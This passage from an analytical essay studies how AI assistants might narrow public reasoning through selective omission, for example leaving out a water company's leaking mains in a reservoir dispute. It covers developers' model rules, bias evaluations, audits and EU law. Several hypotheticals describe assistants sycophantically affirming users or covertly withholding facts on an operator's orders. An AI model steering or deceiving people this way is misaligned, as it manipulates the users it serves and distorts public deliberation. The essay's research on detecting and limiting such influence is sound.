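The wider spread after the AI conversations was statistically significant compared with before, but not compared with the travel group, so the discussions may have had little to do with it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference from the polls, but they did not test this.

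An average can move in the right direction even when individuals do not. Suppose one resident rates the reservoir at 3 and another at 7. If a public discussion moves the first to 5, the average rises from 5 to 6 and the two residents end up closer together. If an assistant moves the second to 9 instead, the average also rises to 6, but the residents end up further apart. The two outcomes would look the same in the main comparison.

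The results are still fairly good evidence that ordinary assistants don't push the public in an arbitrary direction on these topics. They are weaker evidence against capture, because the surveys recorded people's positions and not the considerations behind them. Experts also have to choose what goes into the briefing materials. If they left out the leaks, an assistant that did the same would pass, while one that mentioned them might seem to fail. Hewitt and colleagues recognise that a model could do better than a deliberative poll, and advise against training models to match the benchmark. The benchmark also covers only the US and leaves out issues, such as immigration, on which the facts have changed since the polls.

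### Five cases

The tests are most useful where they disagree. The verdicts in this table are judgements about imagined cases.

| Case | Endorsement | Deliberation | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant narrows a medical worry to the urgent question | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A summary drops a minority view | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on the layout | Depends on other readers |
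| A user asks for one side only | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| An operator gives a covert instruction | Fails | Usually fails | Passes on paper | Passes |
| Several assistants share an omission nobody chose | Fails | Probably fails | Fails | Fails |

Steering can be strong without being capture. In the medical case, someone describes a week of headaches and wonders about stress, coffee and a new pillow. The assistant sets these aside and asks whether the pain came on suddenly and whether they have had any weakness or trouble speaking. This narrows their attention more than anything in the reservoir example, but a good doctor would do the same, and most people would be grateful. It would look more like capture if the assistant never returned to the coffee and the pillow after ruling out an emergency.

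The summary is harder to judge. Suppose a council gets 200 letters about the bus lane, three of which mention the disabled parking, and an official reads an AI summary of the main concerns that omits the parking. The official would have approved in advance of a summary limited to the main concerns, but might well object to this omission. Deliberation doesn't settle the matter either, because a discussion group of 12 randomly chosen letter writers would include at least one of those three people only about 17% of the time. The point would probably come up at a larger event or in a briefing by someone from the clinic. The most important factors may be whether the summary links to the letters and whether anyone else at the council reads them.

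A user who asks only for arguments against the reservoir, perhaps to prepare a speech, knows the other side is missing and can get it with one more question. The deliberation test would still class this as capture, because one-sided material might well lead the user to a different view than a balanced discussion would. This suggests the test is too strict for people who deliberately choose a side. The endorsement test may be too lenient, since someone could happily ask for one side every time for ten years. Even then, the user would be supplying the frame, unless they had picked it up from somebody else.

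In the covert instruction case, a water company tells the assistant on its website not to mention the leaks. This fails the deliberation test, because hardly anyone would accept the instruction once they knew about it. It is also manipulation in Bachrach and Baratz's terms, because the company disguises what it is doing. But a health agency might secretly tell its chatbot to stress the benefits of a vaccine that informed citizens would favour anyway. That would pass the deliberation test and still be manipulation, so the test shouldn't be used alone. The water company wrongs the resident, but the resident can visit other websites and may use the company's only once. The company captures them only if its influence lasts and they have nowhere else to notice the omission.

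In the last case, every assistant the resident might use leaves out the leaks because they rarely appear in the text the models learned from. The resident asks three of them, gets the same considerations each time, and feels well informed. Of the five cases, this is the closest to the working definition of capture, provided that it lasts, even though nobody has manipulated anyone. In *Three‐Dimensional Power*, a discussion of Lukes's book, Dowding (2006) distinguishes morally between people who dominate others knowingly and those who do so without realising it. On Lukes's account, the developers would be responsible only if they could have found out about the omission. That becomes easier to show as researchers publish ways of measuring what assistants omit.

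Whether a person has been captured is therefore a separate question from whether someone has wronged them. Endorsement mainly helps us decide whether someone has treated the person badly, while access and independence bear more directly on whether the person can escape. Deliberation is a check on where the influence leads, and a dishonest process can still pass it.

### Could anything count against it?

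Raymond Wolfinger raised an objection to theories of hidden power that applies equally to epistemic capture. If a theory predicts that people will protest and they don't, either power has kept them quiet or the theory is wrong, and their silence doesn't show which. Someone who believes in capture could likewise treat agreement among users as proof of it, and disagreement as proof that users are still arguing in the assistant's terms.

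Lukes rightly answers that a thing may exist even if it is hard to detect, but the difficulty isn't evidence that it does. His better answer is to look at what people do when the pressure eases or an alternative opens up. He mentions the Czechs' reaction when controls relaxed in 1968, and India's Dalits, once called Untouchables, many of whom converted to religions that preached equality. He admits that such evidence is never conclusive. Crenson's study drew similar evidence from a comparable city without a single dominant company.

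Researchers could apply the same approach to assistants. They would first have people on different sides of a local dispute draw up a list of considerations, and note which ones the assistants usually leave out. Any of the following results would then count against capture on that issue:

- The omissions vary between assistants, or from one week to the next, so that users who ask more than once soon see most of the list.
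- People whom the researchers randomly assigned to rely on assistants for several months name as many of the omitted considerations as those who did without.
- When someone tells users about an omitted consideration, most already knew of it and can explain why they gave it little weight.
- When a newspaper reports the leaks, heavy users of assistants start to mention them as soon as everyone else does.

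The first result would undermine the claim that assistants share a systematic gap. The second and third would undermine the claim that users adopt that gap, and the fourth would show that people can correct it. Neither users' satisfaction with their assistant nor a survey showing unchanged opinions for and against the reservoir would be evidence either way.

The researchers would also have to state in advance how large an effect they expect. They might predict that relying on assistants causes a person to name at least one fewer of ten omitted considerations. If the average difference turned out to be 0.2, with a margin of error of 0.3, the prediction would have failed. Someone could still suspect capture on another issue or after more years of use, but would need a new study to show it.

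## What can developers, regulators and users do about it?

Developers can write rules against one-sided answers and redesign their products, regulators can require disclosure, and users can bring their own questions. Rules and audits address which considerations an assistant presents, while design changes mostly affect whether users adopt them and notice what was left out. There is still little evidence that any of these measures leads people to weigh a wider range of considerations.

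### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies publish long documents on how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) forbids an assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, for example by hiding relevant facts or through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". OpenAI has since revised the document twice. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 revision clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could help with questions like "Why does my town need a reservoir?" The notes list no change to the rules on objectivity.

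In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's equivalent, Askell and Carlsmith treat selective emphasis as deception if it is meant to create a false impression, even when every statement is technically true. They also discuss effects on whole populations more explicitly. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, so they want it to avoid encouraging excessive dependence or "a homogenization of views".

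| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | Describe significant views fairly, with attention in proportion to their acceptance and evidence | Offer several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus |
| Steering | No agenda of the model's own | No influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing |
| Independent thinking | Support users' exploration without constraining their conclusions | Encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude |
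| Omissions | No deliberate withholding of facts that would materially change the user's understanding | A weak duty to volunteer information and a stronger duty not to deceive |
| Changes by operators | Developers may override the default of objectivity | Operators may change the defaults, but may not use deceptive tactics that could harm users |

These rules work best against deliberate steering. A model that leaves out the leaking mains because it never learned about them has no agenda and withholds nothing. Balancing two sides also doesn't guarantee a wide range of considerations. OpenAI's example of a good answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy covers revenue, fairness, investment and capital flight, but not how a tax office would value a private company or a painting, which could determine whether a wealth tax works.

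Operators have considerable freedom under both documents. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the assistant believes in affirmative action, the correct response is to argue against it, although OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. The rules are stricter for ChatGPT itself, where third-party customisation must not make the assistant omit information in ways that undermine people's ability to form informed opinions.

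A water company could therefore probably have an OpenAI model argue for the reservoir on the company's website. It could also explicitly tell the model to withhold information, though OpenAI's separate usage policies forbid some intentional deception. Anthropic lets operators keep information from users for business reasons, but Claude would have to judge whether silence about the leaks was a harmful deception.

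The rules also have to cover questions about the developers. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* quotes a critic's question about how loyalty to Anthropic might affect Claude's answers to researchers who criticise the company. The constitution partly addresses this, since Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to favour Anthropic's interests when helping users. OpenAI similarly includes a critique of OpenAI among the requests its models should fulfil.

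### Do the models follow the rules?

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026), who work at OpenAI, tested the company's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 parts of its Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The test averaged fewer than three conversations per part, so it can't show much about selective emphasis in particular. Guo and Wolfe also caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it matters in real use.

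OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a more relevant test. Researchers wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to emotionally charged, and scored the answers for five kinds of bias. One of the three most common was "asymmetric coverage", which means emphasising one perspective or omitting others when the user hasn't asked for one side. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models.

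OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but that total includes responses about subjects like recipes and computer code. If 1% of responses were about politics, the same estimate would allow for bias in up to 1% of political answers. The test also excluded web search, so it didn't measure bias in the choice of sources. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses against reference answers written by OpenAI. If both the grader and the reference answers missed a consideration, the test would probably not count its absence from a response as bias.

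Publishing rules takes little effort and gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to. Enforcing them takes training and repeated testing, and may make answers longer. Even if an assistant followed the rules perfectly, they would affect only the first step of influence, which is what the assistant selects.

### Changes to the product

Developers can also change how people encounter an answer. Most of the relevant experiments are indirect evidence, because they did not measure the range of considerations people had in mind.

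| Measure | Step it acts on | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn users about bias | Adoption and correction | Warnings failed to reduce the effect of slanted autocomplete | May give false reassurance |
| Show several perspectives | Selection | One-sided and balanced chatbots left people with different beliefs about social media | Longer answers, and somebody has to choose the perspectives |
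| Say what the answer left out | Correction | Little direct evidence | More computing and more to read |
| Ask for the user's view first | Adoption | Reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions in a nutrition task | Effort, and users disliked it |
| Combine several models or personas | Selection and population-wide narrowing | Reduced the loss of variety in creative tasks | More computing |

Showing users several perspectives is of limited use if they read only the one they agree with. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) cites research on political searches in which people using a search tool built on a language model looked for confirmation of their views more than people using conventional search, even when the underlying sources were balanced.

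A note about omissions could be more useful because it gives people a reason to look further. An assistant might end its answer by saying that it had left out construction traffic and the question of ownership. It can't list a point it never thought of, but it could write several drafts and list whatever the final answer lacks. Suppose each draft has a 20% chance of mentioning leaks. If the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten mentions them is:

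1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89, or 89%

This would take roughly ten times as much computing, and it would fail if the model never mentioned leaks. A long list of omissions could also make the important one easy to miss.

Asking for the user's view first has some experimental support outside politics. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, others had to wait for it, and others had to request it. Together, these groups relied on wrong suggestions less than people who immediately got a suggestion and an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which is a commercial problem for any company that adopts them.

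In a political conversation, this measure could backfire. A sycophantic model may support the view a user has stated, and people who have just committed to a position may defend it. A safer version would ask users for considerations instead of a verdict and hide their list from the model until it had answered. The product could then show users which of their points the answer missed.

### What outside researchers need

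Developers' own tests can't settle these questions, partly because the developers choose what to measure. Independent researchers need three kinds of access.

Detecting changes in which issues and considerations assistants emphasise requires repeated audits. A team could ask each major assistant the same questions every week, in several wordings and from accounts with different histories, and count how often each consideration appears. People who know the dispute should write the list of considerations, because a model's list could have the same gaps as the assistants' answers. If a consideration appeared in 30% of answers and then fell to 20%, the team would need about 290 answers before the change and 290 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. That is affordable for one question but expensive for hundreds of questions and a dozen assistants.

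An audit can show that an assistant's answers changed without showing why. When ChatGPT's citations of Reddit collapsed in August 2026, outsiders could only infer the cause from the timing. A public log of updates to retrieval and system prompts would let researchers compare answers before and after each change. Disclosure has already helped the Oxford team, which traced Grok's slant on abortion to a single instruction because X had published the instructions for that feature.

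Developers have reasons for secrecy, because published prompts can help people evade safeguards and details of retrieval can help websites manipulate their ranking. Developers could give sensitive details to vetted researchers and tell the public only the date and purpose of each change. OpenAI promises in its Model Spec to be transparent about significant changes to model behaviour in its own products, including changes made through system messages. Anthropic publishes its rules on what operators may ask of Claude, but users also need to know what a particular operator has asked for.

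The third kind of access is to randomised changes in live products. A developer could randomly show some users notes about omissions, much as the *Washington Post* did with AI answers, then ask consenting users a month later which considerations they would weigh in a local dispute. This would test whether people adopt the considerations they are shown and retain them in ordinary use, which an audit of answers can't do. However, some users would get the worse version, and users' conversations would need careful protection. Researchers should agree on the analysis in advance and be free to publish the result even if the company dislikes it.

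### Testing institutions as well as answers

An AI system's answer can pass every test and still contribute to harm when millions of people receive similar ones. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, therefore proposes evaluating institutions along with models. It describes government as a loop in which citizens make demands, institutions process them, and the public responds to the decisions. AI could disrupt any part of this loop without giving any bad answers.

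A public consultation can verify everyone's identity so that nobody can flood it with fake submissions, but officials may still misread the letters if most people write them with AI. A polished, well-argued letter used to suggest that its author had put in some effort, but now it may not.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues make seven recommendations. They want researchers to simulate institutional failures before they happen, developers to train models that support healthy public reasoning, and governments to limit AI's autonomy in their work. The other four concern institutions: safety thresholds that depend on AI's capabilities, records of decisions, the use of several suppliers, and channels for public deliberation. For the bus lane, a simulation might generate 10,000 AI-written letters and check whether council staff still noticed the few about disabled parking. This would test population-wide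 narrowing and correction together. But simulated citizens don't reliably behave like real ones, so a council should also run the test with letters from residents.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research consider future AI systems that investigate questions and shape public knowledge with little human supervision. They argue that people should trust such systems only if the systems are demonstrably competent, open to being proved wrong, and honest and careful with evidence. They also propose technical records of where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's resilience.

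A sanctuary might be a school course in which pupils investigate a local dispute without AI, or a town archive that keeps residents' original letters as well as summaries of them. Provenance would help people correct an answer, and sanctuaries would preserve sources and skills that don't depend on the same models. Someone would have to maintain the archive, and pupils would give up some useful help. The benefits of these proposals have yet to be tested.

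### What EU law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which legislators adopted in 2024, bans certain manipulative uses of AI. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It has four main elements:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
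3. People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second element covers effects as well as aims, and according to the Act's preamble, the significant harm doesn't have to be intended, so good intentions alone are not a defense. The Act could plausibly apply to an assistant that secretly steered patients away from a treatment they needed.

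The reservoir case is much harder to fit in. If the water company told its assistant to deceive people about the leaks, the technique might qualify. But a prosecutor would also have to show that it changed residents' decisions and that this probably caused significant harm. Slightly higher support for a reservoir in a consultation may not be enough. If several assistants leave out the same information by accident, the first element probably isn't met, because nobody has purposefully used a manipulative technique. And if the effect is a small shift across a million people, it may be impossible to show that any one person's decision changed.

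According to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026), the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, focus on systemic risks, harmful content and threats to democratic processes. They don't directly address small changes of meaning that add up as AI edits or explains people's posts. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, calls this a form of influence that "the law has yet to catch up with".

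This account of what the laws were written to do is convincing, but a regulator could still argue that a large, persistent slant before an election threatens the democratic process. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the AI Act, the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk and the Council of Europe's AI treaty. They think these frameworks mostly address individual harms and specific uses, and offer few tools for assessing what happens when much of society depends on the same models.

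### Who decides what counts as balanced?

Lawmakers could require assistants to be balanced, but whoever defined balance would gain some of the power over what people think about that the rule was meant to limit.

Even OpenAI's reasonable-sounding formula requires a choice. It gives views attention in proportion to both their acceptance and the evidence for them, which can point in different directions. Suppose 100 residents each name the consideration that matters most to them, and an assistant divides a 300-word answer according to their replies:

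| Consideration | Residents | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Dry summers | 60 | 180 |
| Water bills | 37 | 111 |
| Leaking mains | 3 | 9 |

If the evidence shows that repairing the leaks would make the reservoir unnecessary, nine words about them are far too few. But to spend most of the answer on the leaks, the assistant or its developer would have to judge that 97 residents have their priorities wrong. A rule that allotted space only by how many people accept a consideration would also tend to keep little-known considerations obscure, because people can't support a consideration they haven't heard of.

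Consulting the public helps only partly. OpenAI compared people's preferences among AI answers with a model's rankings based on the Model Spec, and found that they agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on the principle of objectivity, but disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and critiques of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. People may therefore agree that an assistant should be objective but disagree about which answers are objective.

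Governments have interests of their own. Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* describes a US executive order from July 2025 that barred "woke" AI from federal contracts and demanded "ideological neutrality". Because the government is a major customer, its definition of neutrality could influence the products the public uses. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that governments buying AI hand authority over values to the companies that write the models' rules.

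Disclosure is a safer basis for law than a general duty of balance. A regulator can require a company to record changes to its assistant, give independent auditors access and tell users when an operator has restricted a topic, without deciding how much space an answer should give each consideration. Auditors would still choose which considerations to count, but several groups could publish competing lists. Disclosure may change nothing, however, if nobody reads it or acts on it.

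### Competition and shared omissions

Competition between assistants is another way to avoid a single definition of balance. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude partly because it expects those who impose overly restrictive rules to lose users in an open market. Users could also compare assistants, and one company's mistake would affect fewer people. Competition could therefore help counter both dependence and population-wide narrowing. Some evidence supports this approach, since models have taken opposite positions on issues such as sanctuary cities.

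But people can't punish an omission they don't notice, and competing assistants may all make the same one. Suppose each of three assistants leaves out the leaks in 60% of its answers. If their omissions are independent, someone who asks all three will miss the leaks only 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If they always omit the leaks on the same occasions, that person will miss them 60% of the time, and asking more such assistants won't help.

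Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect competition to increase variety in scientific research, where a model that repeats familiar ideas is less useful. They expect less pressure for variety in government communications, law, regulated industries and everyday conversation, where customers often prefer safe, consistent answers. They also point out that newspapers can challenge one another's errors in public, whereas conversations with assistants are private. Public audits would make assistants' errors visible to rival companies, which could then challenge them.

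Public bodies can create some demand for variety by buying from more than one supplier. A council might have two models summarise the same letters and ask staff to examine the differences. This costs more, and it helps only if the models differ in what they omit, so the council should test them on letters known to raise minority concerns before signing contracts.

### What users can do

For a decision that matters, such as a vote on a reservoir, the simplest precaution is to spend a few minutes writing down some considerations before asking an assistant. This protects the user's own starting points and makes it easier to see what the assistant added. It is hardly worthwhile for minor decisions such as choosing a restaurant.

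Users can also ask questions that don't assume an answer, such as "What would the town need to know before deciding whether to build a reservoir?" instead of "Why do we need a reservoir?" They can then ask which groups the plan would affect and what each might add to the answer. Asking for less conventional answers may also help a little.

These prompts can't produce facts the assistant has no access to. To find those, the resident could read the water company's leakage figures or call the retired engineer who writes to the local paper. That takes longer than asking a second chatbot, but the engineer is less likely than the chatbot to leave out the leaks.
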